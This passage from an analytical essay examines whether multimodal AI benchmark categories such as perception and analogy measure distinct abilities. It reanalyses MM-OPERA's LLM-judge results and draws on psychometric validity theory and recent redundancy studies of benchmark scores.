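Huang and colleagues compared 300 of GPT-4o's marks with those of eight human graders. The marks matched exactly in 78.3% of cases and never differed by more than one point. This is good agreement for open-ended answers, although some of it would happen by chance because so many answers earn a 2. The reported average difference of 0.077 makes the agreement look closer than it is. Since 65 of the 300 marks were off by a point, the average size of the difference must be about 0.22. The reported figure is presumably smaller because marks that were too high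 cancelled out marks that were too low.

The judge did less well on the details of reasoning. On 200 paths, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for reasonableness and 0.68 for distinctiveness. It agreed with the human majority on knowledgeability 83.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Longer answers also tended to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.38 after the team set aside the short answers that scored 1. The team calls this bias minimal and notes that good answers often need more explanation. That is true, but the correlation alone can't separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers.

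GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. Huang and colleagues write that they excluded it from judging itself, but according to the caption of their main results table it judged every model. They marked the 500-item samples a second time with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese language model, and concluded that GPT-4o hardly favoured itself. GPT-4o's own score rate was almost the same under both judges, at 67.8% on RIA, but DeepSeek-V3 gave most of the other models higher scores. GPT-4o came first under both judges, but its lead over the other models' average was smaller under DeepSeek-V3, falling from 12 points to 9 on RIA and from 13 to 8 on ICA. This could be mild self-preference, or DeepSeek-V3 may just score weak answers more leniently.

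Other ranks varied more between the two judges, although Huang and colleagues write that both ranked the models in the same order. On the ICA sample, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max rose from sixth place under GPT-4o to second under DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to eighth.

With GPT-4o as the judge, all nine models scored 3 to 12 points higher on the 500 sampled RIA items than on the full RIA set. A random sample of that size should usually be within about two points of the full result, so perhaps the sampling was not quite random or the grading procedure changed between runs. On ICA, the sample and the full set mostly agree.

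### Models and people

Twenty-four students provided the human baseline. They answered 485 RIA and 436 ICA questions, with fewer than 40 per student, so nearly every question had a single human answer. The team gave the students only questions that needed widely accessible knowledge, which probably helped them somewhat, since the models answered the full set.

| | RIA score rate | RIA answers scoring 4 | ICA score rate | ICA answers scoring 4 |
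|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61.9% | 22.8% | 68.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 60.1% | 23.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 60.3% | 19.9% | 61.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 10.9% | 58.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 9.3% | 49.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3% | 5.4% | 53.5% | 1.1% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are far below humans at association. This is right for ICA, where students earned full marks more than twice as often as the best model, but too strong for RIA. On RIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks more often than the students by one percentage point, which is well within sampling error for 485 answers. However, 49% of the students' answers scored at least 3 points, compared with 42% of Gemini's.

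The team also writes that most models do better on RIA than on ICA. Nine of the sixteen models did better on ICA by score rate, with overall averages of 48.9% for RIA and 50.3% for ICA, but all sixteen did better on RIA by share of full marks. Models seem to find a passable analogy fairly easily and an excellent one only rarely, so which task is harder depends on the measure.

These results are old for this field. The Claude version dates from June 2024 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview from May 2025, and the project page covers no newer models. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the gap between models and students in particular may no longer exist.

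### Same concepts, different pictures

Many RIA items repeat a pair of concepts with new pictures, so Huang and colleagues could test how much the choice of picture matters. They grouped the items that share a pair and measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores in each group. If a model recognises both concepts in every version, it has to find the same link each time.

GPT-4o was the most consistent, with an average range of 0.44 points on the 0-to-4 scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a range of 1.22, and VILA1.5, an open model, had a range of 1.34, about a third of the scale. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models make associations based on surface features and lack robust concepts.

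Some of this variation is probably noise, because a model can answer differently when it sees the same pictures twice, and the judge can mark the same answer differently. The team doesn't report repeated runs with identical pictures, which would show how much of the variation is noise. A narrow range isn't always a good sign. GLM-4V, another open model, had a narrower range than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored only about 25% on these items, roughly what a model would get by always giving up. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain why VILA1.5 varied three times as much as GPT-4o, so a score for Functional Links, for example, probably depends partly on the choice of photographs.

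Besides replacing pictures with text, the team showed the models 400 pairs of pictures in reverse order, which shouldn't affect the link between them. GPT-4o's score stayed the same for 69% of the pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash's for 59% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 40%. Pro tended to do better with the original order. Repeated runs would have helped here too, but random noise can't produce a systematic preference for one order.

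### Scores by category

Huang and colleagues present the category results as radar charts and a short description, without a table of scores. Models did relatively well on Semantic Object and Causal Connections and relatively badly on Abstract Interpretation and Functional Links. Their relative strengths were similar in both tasks.

So perception and conception each include one of the strong categories and one of the weak ones. As in MMBench, the top-level averages would hide this pattern. The middle tier doesn't capture it either, because Causal Connections and Functional Links are both in the Logic group. This suggests that the fine categories contain information that the broader ones lose, although that information could reflect which items are difficult rather than separate abilities.

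The category names are an unreliable guide to what the scores measure. The cookie, zodiac and musical note items all count towards the Causal Connections score, but a model could solve them without any causal reasoning. If such items are common, models may have scored well in this category for reasons unrelated to understanding cause and effect.

Abstract Interpretation has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues define it as the recognition of abstract concepts and symbolic patterns. They also sort their items by type of relationship, and one type, Metaphor, has a very similar definition, connecting things through abstract or symbolic meanings. Yet on RIA, Metaphor was the easiest of the three relationship types for nearly all models, while Abstract Interpretation was one of the hardest categories. The two labels may cover different items, or metaphorical links may need fewer hops. Whatever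 the reason, it would be risky to conclude from the category score that models are bad at abstraction.

Scores also varied widely by subject. The best models scored about 65 to 75% on associations about cities, but scores were only around 30 to 45% for everyday objects and food. Functional Links may well contain many everyday objects, since tools and utensils have obvious functions. If it does, its low score could come from the objects and have little to do with understanding functions. Comparing functional and causal items about the same kinds of objects would help separate the two explanations.

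## What would show that a category measures a distinct ability?

The evidence needed depends on which of three claims designers are making when they give a group of items a name such as "analogical reasoning".

| Claim | What it means for "analogical reasoning" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A useful sorting of tasks | The items resemble one another, and it helps to report them together | Independent annotators assign the same labels, and users find the groups helpful |
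| A separate dimension of difference among models | Some models are better or worse at analogy than their other scores would suggest | Scores from many models |
| A separate process inside a model | Something in the model handles analogies and could fail or improve by itself | Experiments that change one part of a model, or its input, and leave the rest alone |

Checking a benchmark's coverage requires only that the categories sort its tasks in a useful way. Choosing a model for its analogy score assumes that analogy is a separate dimension of ability, and deciding which part of a model to retrain assumes that the categories correspond to separate processes inside the model.

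Evidence for separate dimensions doesn't establish separate processes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as intelligence, that researchers infer from a pattern of scores. Differences in intelligence may explain why Einstein would outscore somebody else on a test, but they don't explain how he arrived at his answers. A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. For example, platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that this equivalence holds for intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues add that a statistical model can fit a population without fitting most of its members.

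The number of dimensions in AI models' scores may not match the number of separate mechanisms inside each model. Suppose every company that enlarges its language model also improves its image encoder. Perception and analogy scores would rise together and look like one dimension, even if each model used separate parts for the two tasks. Now suppose several companies use the same network design but train it on different mixtures of photographs and puzzles. Their models' scores could vary along two dimensions even if the same parts of the network handled both kinds of item.

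### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. In their example, a test that might measure anxiety correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are. Both results fit anxiety, but the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. The test's negligible correlations with social class and career aims make that explanation unlikely.

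Designers of an analogy category might predict that its scores correlate strongly with scores on another team's analogy test, moderately with logic scores, and only weakly with scores for reading small print. They would then test these predictions on many models.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. For example, if designers define analogy as independent of perception, but their analogy score correlates at 0.7 with a perception score, the two scores share 49% of their variation (0.7 squared). At least 49% of the reliable variation in the analogy score would then be irrelevant to analogy as the designers defined it.

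Few psychologists meet this standard themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers often refer to construct validity but rarely quantify it with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and acted on, not of the test itself. He described two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow, as an analogy category would be if every item were about shared functions. It can also be too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as analogy scores would if the pictures were tiny and blurry. But whether a reason is unrelated depends on how the score is used. A company that wants a model to compare poor scans of old documents may want the test to include blurry pictures.

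Michael Kane, who refined Messick's approach, treated validation as an argument in which every step from score to decision needs support. For an analogy category, the steps might be:

- the judge's marks reflect the quality of the answers;
- the items represent analogy items in general;
- models that solve such items also handle analogies outside the benchmark;
- a higher score is therefore a good reason to choose a model.

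Borsboom and colleagues proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the score instead of looking for correlations with other attributes. By this definition, an analogy score is valid only if models have an ability to draw analogies and differences in that ability cause differences in the scores. Showing this would probably require identifying the process inside a model that connects an armadillo with Kevlar, then showing that disrupting it lowers the score.

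### Do benchmarks need nomological networks?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best one for current AI models. He writes about language models, but his reasons apply to multimodal models too.

He thinks the causal account demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in certain ways, and researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane avoid this problem but offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Such a network is also more practical to build for models than for people, because running another benchmark on the same models is easy,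 whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people many tests.

Freiesleben therefore wants designers to draw up a network before they write any items. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into capability scores and check whether those scores correlate as predicted. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The definitions in most benchmark taxonomies don't imply predictions of this kind, so no pattern of scores could contradict them.

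The most serious objection is Borsboom's: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Scores can correlate in the predicted way for the wrong reason, for example because the models with the most training do well at everything. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure should produce systematic correlations, so a match with the predicted pattern is at least a necessary condition. He thinks a match gives some justification for using the word "reasoning" even if there is no such structure. This defends claims about dimensions well, but a necessary condition is not enough to support claims about processes.

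When the scores don't match the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. He recommends that researchers usually doubt the benchmark first, which is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but a team that always did so would never discover that one of its categories was a mistake. Cronbach and Meehl thought repeated negative results should force researchers to give up the claim that a test reflects a construct.

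### Separating ability from test format

Two scores can also correlate because the tests have the same format. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and the method it uses. Separating the two requires at least two traits and two methods. Researchers test everyone on every combination and put the correlations between the scores in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

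Suppose a team tests 40 models on perception and analogy, using both multiple-choice questions and free responses marked by an LLM judge. Each model gets four scores, so there are six correlations between them. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Scores compared | Two abilities | Method effect only |
|---|---|---|
| Perception in both formats | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Analogy in both formats | 0.70 | 0.30 |
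| Perception and analogy, both multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Perception and analogy, both free response | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Multiple-choice perception and free-response analogy | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Free-response perception and multiple-choice analogy | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first, for convergent validity, is that scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate substantially. The other three concern discriminant validity. The same-trait correlations should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. They should also be higher than correlations between different traits tested by the same method. The last requirement is that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, and researchers need at least three traits to check this.

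The "two abilities" results meet the three requirements that apply. Models that are good at perception in one format are usually good at it in the other, and perception scores predict analogy scores less well. In the "method effect only" results, the format matters far more than the supposed ability. This could happen if some models were good at eliminating wrong options while others wrote the long answers that the judge preferred.

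A team that tested each ability in only one format could misread the second set of results. If it used multiple choice for both, it would find a correlation of 0.80 and might conclude that perception and analogy are nearly the same ability. If it tested perception by multiple choice and analogy by free response, it would find a correlation of 0.30 and might conclude that they are distinct. Neither conclusion would be justified. Small differences between entries in the table would also mean little, because with 40 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.50 to 0.83.

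Models had similar strengths on both MM-OPERA tasks, but both tasks use only judged free responses, so the category scores could partly reflect that method rather than distinct abilities.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a study that tested people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with both verbal and pictorial items. Scores for the same subject in different formats correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, while scores for different subjects in the same format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor, shared by all four scores, explained 61% of the systematic variation. Format explained a little over 21%, and subject a little over 11%. Campbell and Fiske warned that the general factor had no clear interpretation. It might have reflected experience in industrial workshops, which could have taught people both subjects, or skill at taking multiple-choice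 tests.

Some named abilities have failed this kind of check. In data from the 1930s that Campbell and Fiske rearranged, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a general test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data therefore showed no sign of a separate social ability.

Researchers have begun to adapt the matrix to language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes traits that include how much a model's answers change when someone rewords the question. It excludes logic, arithmetic and computer code because it represents answers as points in a space where similar texts should lie close together, and changing one character can ruin a program. Campbell and Fiske's original matrix doesn't have this limit. It needs only a score for each model on each test, so it can include perception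 and analogy.

### A taxonomy with 120 abilities

J. P. Guilford's Structure of Intellect, a theory of human intelligence from the 1950s and 1960s, was much more detailed than most benchmark taxonomies. Guilford combined five mental operations, such as memory and evaluation, with four kinds of content and six kinds of product to get 120 abilities. Later versions had as many as 180. Analogies between shapes and analogies between words counted as different abilities because their content differed. Like benchmark designers, Guilford worked out his categories in advance, but he then tested many groups of people and reported finding separate factors for most of the abilities.

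Guilford's evidence came from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests with a smaller number of factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, they reproduce the correlations between tests as ΛΛᵀ, where Λ is a table of how strongly each test depends on each factor. But any rotation T gives (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so infinitely many sets of factors fit the data equally well. The researcher has to choose among them, and Guilford's group often chose the rotation that came closest to his theory.

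Horn and Knapp (1973), in *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, showed that this evidence was weak by using the same procedure to test randomly generated theories, which received comparable support. The procedure was very unlikely to reject a theory, so its support for Guilford's meant little. Anyone who uses factor analysis to defend a benchmark's categories should check that a random grouping of the same items does worse.

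Guilford's categories had some merit. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) statistically tested how well his scheme and a rival fit seven of his data sets. Versions with uncorrelated factors failed the tests. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's scheme fit better than the rival, so the abilities seemed to be related.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, now the most widely used account of human abilities, allows for these correlations. It combines work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets. The model has narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and a general factor at the top. Two of the broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which covers new problems and analogies, and visual processing, which covers tasks such as imagining a rotated shape. People who are good at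 one tend to be good at the other, and the general factor represents what the two abilities share.

This is the closest human parallel to the split between perception and conception, but the two differ in important ways. Tests of visual processing assume that people can already see the shapes, while many perception items in benchmarks test only whether a model has recognised an object. CHC also treats acquired knowledge as a separate broad ability. MERA Multi does something similar, but most benchmarks divide knowledge between perception and conception.

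Even the CHC model may contain too many abilities. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of Carroll's data with newer methods and found that he probably extracted too many broad factors in most of the data sets. Almost all the broad factors added little or nothing to what general intelligence already explained. Two abilities can therefore be statistically distinct without justifying separate scores.

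### Why human factors may not apply to models

Even if psychologists agreed that visual processing and fluid reasoning are distinct in people, applying that result to AI models would require measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two groups. A person and a model with the same ability should have the same chance of getting each score.

In a simple factor model, a test score is

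x = τ + λθ + ε,

where θ is the ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, τ is the expected score when θ is zero, and ε is the remaining variation. Invariance first requires that the same tests belong to the same factors in both groups. The values of λ must then match, so that a given difference in ability has the same effect on scores. To compare the average abilities of the two groups, τ has to match as well. If small print made an analogy test harder for models but not for people, τ would be lower for models, and they would seem worse at analogy than they are.

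Messick called whether a score's meaning holds across populations "a persistent and perennial empirical question", and there are good reasons to doubt that it holds here. A model may have seen a published intelligence test during training and be able to answer from memory where a person has to reason. Abilities may also be related differently in models than in people. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can be very good at reasoning but very poor at working memory, two abilities that are closely correlated in people. He still recommends starting from the CHC model, because people tend to understand words like "reasoning" in their human sense, but he expects that researchers may have to revise it for AI. Invariance can also fail between two AI models, for example if only one saw the test items in training.

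The general factor may also have a different cause in models than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied a standard factor model to language models' scores and found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect model size. Size, the number of adjustable values in a network, strongly predicts performance across many tasks, and human populations have nothing equivalent. The data came from text-only tests, so the effect could be weaker for multimodal models. But if it holds for them too, perception and conception scores could rise together mainly because some models are larger than others.

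## Do models that do well in one category do well in the others?

On most benchmarks, a model that scores high in one category tends to score high in the others, which makes it hard to show that the categories measure different abilities. MMLU-Pro, which tests language models' academic knowledge in 14 subject categories, is an extreme case. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.95 between MMLU-Pro's categories, and of 0.99 between mathematics and physics. Multimodal categories seem to overlap less, but the amount depends heavily on which models researchers compare and how they score the answers.

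### Comparing rankings

Researchers often measure this overlap with Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order in which two categories place the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them, so it doesn't matter if one category is much harder than the other. Suppose five models have these ranks:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on reading text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
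| Rank on spatial relations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Four of the five models differ by one place between the two rankings, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, used this to measure how redundant a category is. They assumed that categories testing similar abilities should rank models similarly, and that very different rankings suggest fairly independent abilities. For a benchmark with m categories, the redundancy of category i is its average correlation with all the others:

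redundancy(i) = (sum of ρ between i and each other category) / (m − 1).

A category can have a low average correlation with the others even if it duplicates one of them. If one of MMBench's 20 categories ranked models exactly like one other category and was uncorrelated with the remaining 18, its redundancy would be 1/19, or about 0.05. The individual correlations are therefore more useful than the average for deciding which categories to merge.

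### Which MMBench categories overlap

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to MMBench, using a public collection of results. They analysed the 50 models with the best overall scores separately from the 50 with the worst.

Among the best 50 models, the image emotion and social relation categories overlapped strongly. Understanding structured images, such as tables and diagrams, overlapped with reading text, spatial relationships, physical properties and relations in nature. The benchmark counts image emotion and reading text as perception but social relation and structured images as reasoning, so both sets of overlaps cross its top-level division.

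Models' scores on celebrity recognition were less closely related to their scores in the other categories. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the task's reliance on knowledge. Some models, such as GPT-4V, also refuse to name real people, which could contribute.

Image topic and image scene also had low rank correlations with the other categories, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of judging a whole image. But their Pearson correlations, which take into account the size of the gaps between scores, were higher. This may be because most strong models scored almost the same on these categories. Their order would then be mostly chance, while a few models with clearly lower scores could still produce a high Pearson correlation.

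A low correlation can also come from items that don't belong in a test. Zhang and colleagues compared four multimodal mathematics benchmarks on 37 models and found that MathVista correlated least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions fell outside traditional mathematics, including general questions about pictures. When the team removed the general questions, MathVista's correlations with the other benchmarks rose significantly.

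### Are strong models more specialised?

Among the worst 50 models, scores on most pairs of MMBench categories correlated above 0.6, and nearly every category was more redundant than among the best 50. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, and on SEED-Bench, another broad multimodal benchmark.

They attribute this to how abilities develop. Weak models lack basic skills, so improving those skills raises their scores in every category. Strong models already have the basics, and harder tasks bring out their different strengths. This could be true, but two statistical effects would produce the same pattern even if strong models were no more specialised than weak ones.

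One is restricted range. Correlations usually fall when the people or models in a sample are similar. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the best 50 models have similar general ability, small strengths and weaknesses will change their order more easily.

The other is measurement noise. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences and not from chance. Noise weakens the correlation between two tests according to the attenuation formula:

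observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Two tests of the same ability have a true correlation of 1. If each has a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlation will be √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might well conclude that they measure two related but distinct abilities.

Here is how large the two effects could be in an invented example, where weak models average 50% and strong ones 85%:

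| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 10 points | 4 points |
| Correlation if each category also has its own real variation of 4 points, without noise | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Correlation if both categories test one ability, with noise from 125 items each | 0.83 | 0.61 |

In the second row, the models' particular strengths are equally large in both groups, and the correlation falls only because strong models differ less in general ability. In the third row, the models have no particular strengths. The noise in that row is somewhat overstated, because every model answers the same items and an easy set raises all their scores together. The direction of the effect would still be the same.

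Other evidence suggests that both effects matter. Zhang and colleagues drew random subsets of items from 18 benchmarks and checked how well each subset reproduced the full ranking. They needed more items to rank the best 50 models reliably than the worst 50. They interpret this as lower redundancy among the items, but we would also expect it if the best models had similar scores. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *DatBench* that 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 65% and 80% on older general benchmarks, including MMBench, which is a narrow range for such different models.

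Zhang and colleagues could test their explanation by splitting each category's items in half, using the agreement between the halves to estimate the category's reliability, and correcting the correlations for noise. They could then check whether a strong model's category scores vary more around its own average than a weak model's do. They report neither analysis, so the lower correlations among strong models are only weak evidence of specialisation. Excluding models that do badly at everything, as they advise, would also restrict the range of scores and probably lower the correlations on most benchmarks, whether or not the categories were distinct.

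Sha and Zhao sorted 4,576 text-only language models by their average score on six benchmarks and examined them in overlapping groups of 500. For each group they calculated an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if a single dimension accounts for all the variation in scores and 6 if six unrelated dimensions contribute equally. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. So over most of the range, scores on the different benchmarks were more closely related among stronger models, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found.

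Sha and Zhao think the variety at the top reflects different training philosophies, such as a focus on reasoning or on following instructions. The decline remained when they gave every benchmark the same spread within each group, so a few benchmarks with widely spread scores didn't cause it. Equalizing the spread doesn't remove the effects of restricted range or noise, because correlations don't depend on the scale of scores. The weakest models might look varied because many of their answers are guesses.

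### Removing what all the categories share

If some models are better at nearly everything, most categories will correlate whatever they measure. Researchers can ask instead whether two categories still correlate among models of equal general ability. The answer is a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between categories x and y, and each also correlates with general ability g, then

partial r = (r(xy) − r(xg) × r(yg)) / √((1 − r(xg)²)(1 − r(yg)²)).

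If two categories correlate at 0.66 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is (0.66 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.06. General ability therefore accounts for almost all of the correlation between them.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 open models on 13 tasks with document images, including copying text, summarising and answering questions about tables. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after the team controlled for the models' general quality. Tasks in the same family, such as the two that involve copying out a page, remained correlated.

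This is some of the better evidence that families of tasks can measure different things, but tasks in the same family may correlate partly because they share a scoring rule. Both copying tasks use the same character-by-character measure, both classification tasks use label accuracy, and the table and chart questions both require matching numbers.

If researchers control for general ability by averaging the same tasks they are comparing, the calculation itself lowers the remaining correlations. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) avoided this problem by estimating general ability from nine other benchmarks. It compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotics-related skills. All the correlations between the 12 were positive, and their average fell from 0.487 to 0.250 after controlling for general ability. So these benchmarks still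 had something in common besides general ability, perhaps spatial skill.

Navasardyan and Davtyan also tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the other 11. RealWorldQA, RoboSpatial and BLINK were the hardest to predict. They think these benchmarks contain distinct information, but they acknowledge that noise could have the same effect, because random scores can't be predicted from other benchmarks.

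Joshi and colleagues come closest to directly supporting a split between perception and conception. Across 26 small models, scores on charts, mathematics and general visual questions formed one cluster, which the team called reasoning. Scores on reading text, spatial reasoning and diagrams formed another, which they called perception. Scores on charts and general questions correlated at 0.90. Mathematics and spatial reasoning scores correlated at −0.19, which the team saw as a sign of a trade-off.

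The strong correlation is convincing, but a correlation of −0.19 across so few models doesn't establish a trade-off. With 26 independent models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.21, so the true relationship could be mildly positive. The cluster names are also questionable. Joshi and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks such as MMBench mainly test reasoning, but MMBench's designers classify 12 of its 20 categories as perception.

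### Knowledge, reasoning and test format

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, mostly using the designers' own descriptions. Then they tested whether results agreed more between benchmarks for the same concept than between benchmarks for different ones.

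The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models used the required answer format. That left 48 benchmarks, 37 of which had right-or-wrong marks for individual items.

The study's benchmarks are mainly text. Its reasoning category includes math word problems and law school admission questions, its knowledge category includes medical exams, and its comprehension category covers understanding written passages. The study is therefore evidence about finer divisions within conception, not about whether conception differs from visual perception.

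Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other concepts, capability benchmarks for the same concept had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as benchmarks for different concepts. For example, a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly to a knowledge benchmark as to another reasoning benchmark.

Desai and colleagues checked this at the level of single items with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty from right and wrong answers. In their version, the probability that model m gets item i right is

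P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ)),

where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict the fifth of the answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks test different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better.

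| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If knowledge and reasoning were distinct, allowing for separate abilities should help most with pairs of one knowledge benchmark and one reasoning benchmark. It helped less with those pairs than with pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues conclude that these tests don't measure distinguishable concepts.

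The last row shows that the method can detect a difference. Models score higher on refusal benchmarks for declining harmful requests and lower on over-refusal benchmarks for declining harmless ones. This is an easy case because scores on the two tend to move in opposite directions, whereas a single ability in this formula can only raise both scores or lower both. Two distinct but positively related abilities would be harder to tell apart.

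General ability could also hide a real distinction between knowledge and reasoning, and the paper lists the lack of a control for it as a limitation. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in each benchmark's scores, the ability the benchmark is meant to test for 5%, and everything else for 15%. Two reasoning benchmarks would then correlate at 0.85, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at 0.80, a gap that is easy to miss with 53 models. After removing general ability, the correlations would be 0.25 and 0. The results are good evidence that knowledge and reasoning scores mostly provide the same information about these models, but they don't rule out a small difference between the two abilities.

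The paper notes other limits as well. Benchmark designers often define their concepts vaguely, so a low correlation can mean either that a test is poor or that two teams used the same word for different things. The item-level method assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which probably isn't true of all of them. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later, so older models alone don't explain them.

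Desai and colleagues also tested for method effects, much as Campbell and Fiske's matrix does. They predicted how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that must match a reference answer, and free responses marked by an LLM judge. Shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as shared concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138. When they distinguished only between judged and other benchmarks, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526 and shared concept had no detectable positive effect.

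All the judged benchmarks in this comparison measure refusal, and nearly all the refusal benchmarks are judged. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether refusal tests agree with one another because they share a judge or because refusing really is different from reasoning. The most informative case is a multiple-choice refusal test, which resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled the judged refusal tests. That supports an effect of format, but it is a single benchmark.

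The results for social bias are more persuasive, because several benchmarks measure both gender and racial bias. The correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender scores from two different benchmarks, so the design of the test mattered far more than the kind of bias it was supposed to measure.

One of these benchmarks, BBQ, may not primarily measure bias. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information.

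A shared answer format could also raise correlations between multimodal benchmarks. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's data, two tests of pointing at objects or free space correlated at 0.860, one of the highest figures in the study. They were the only two of the 12 benchmarks that required image coordinates as answers; the other ten were multiple choice. Some models may just be better at writing coordinates, which would raise their scores on both tests. A multiple-choice test of the same pointing skill would help show how much of the correlation comes from the format.

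### Differences between models and processes inside them

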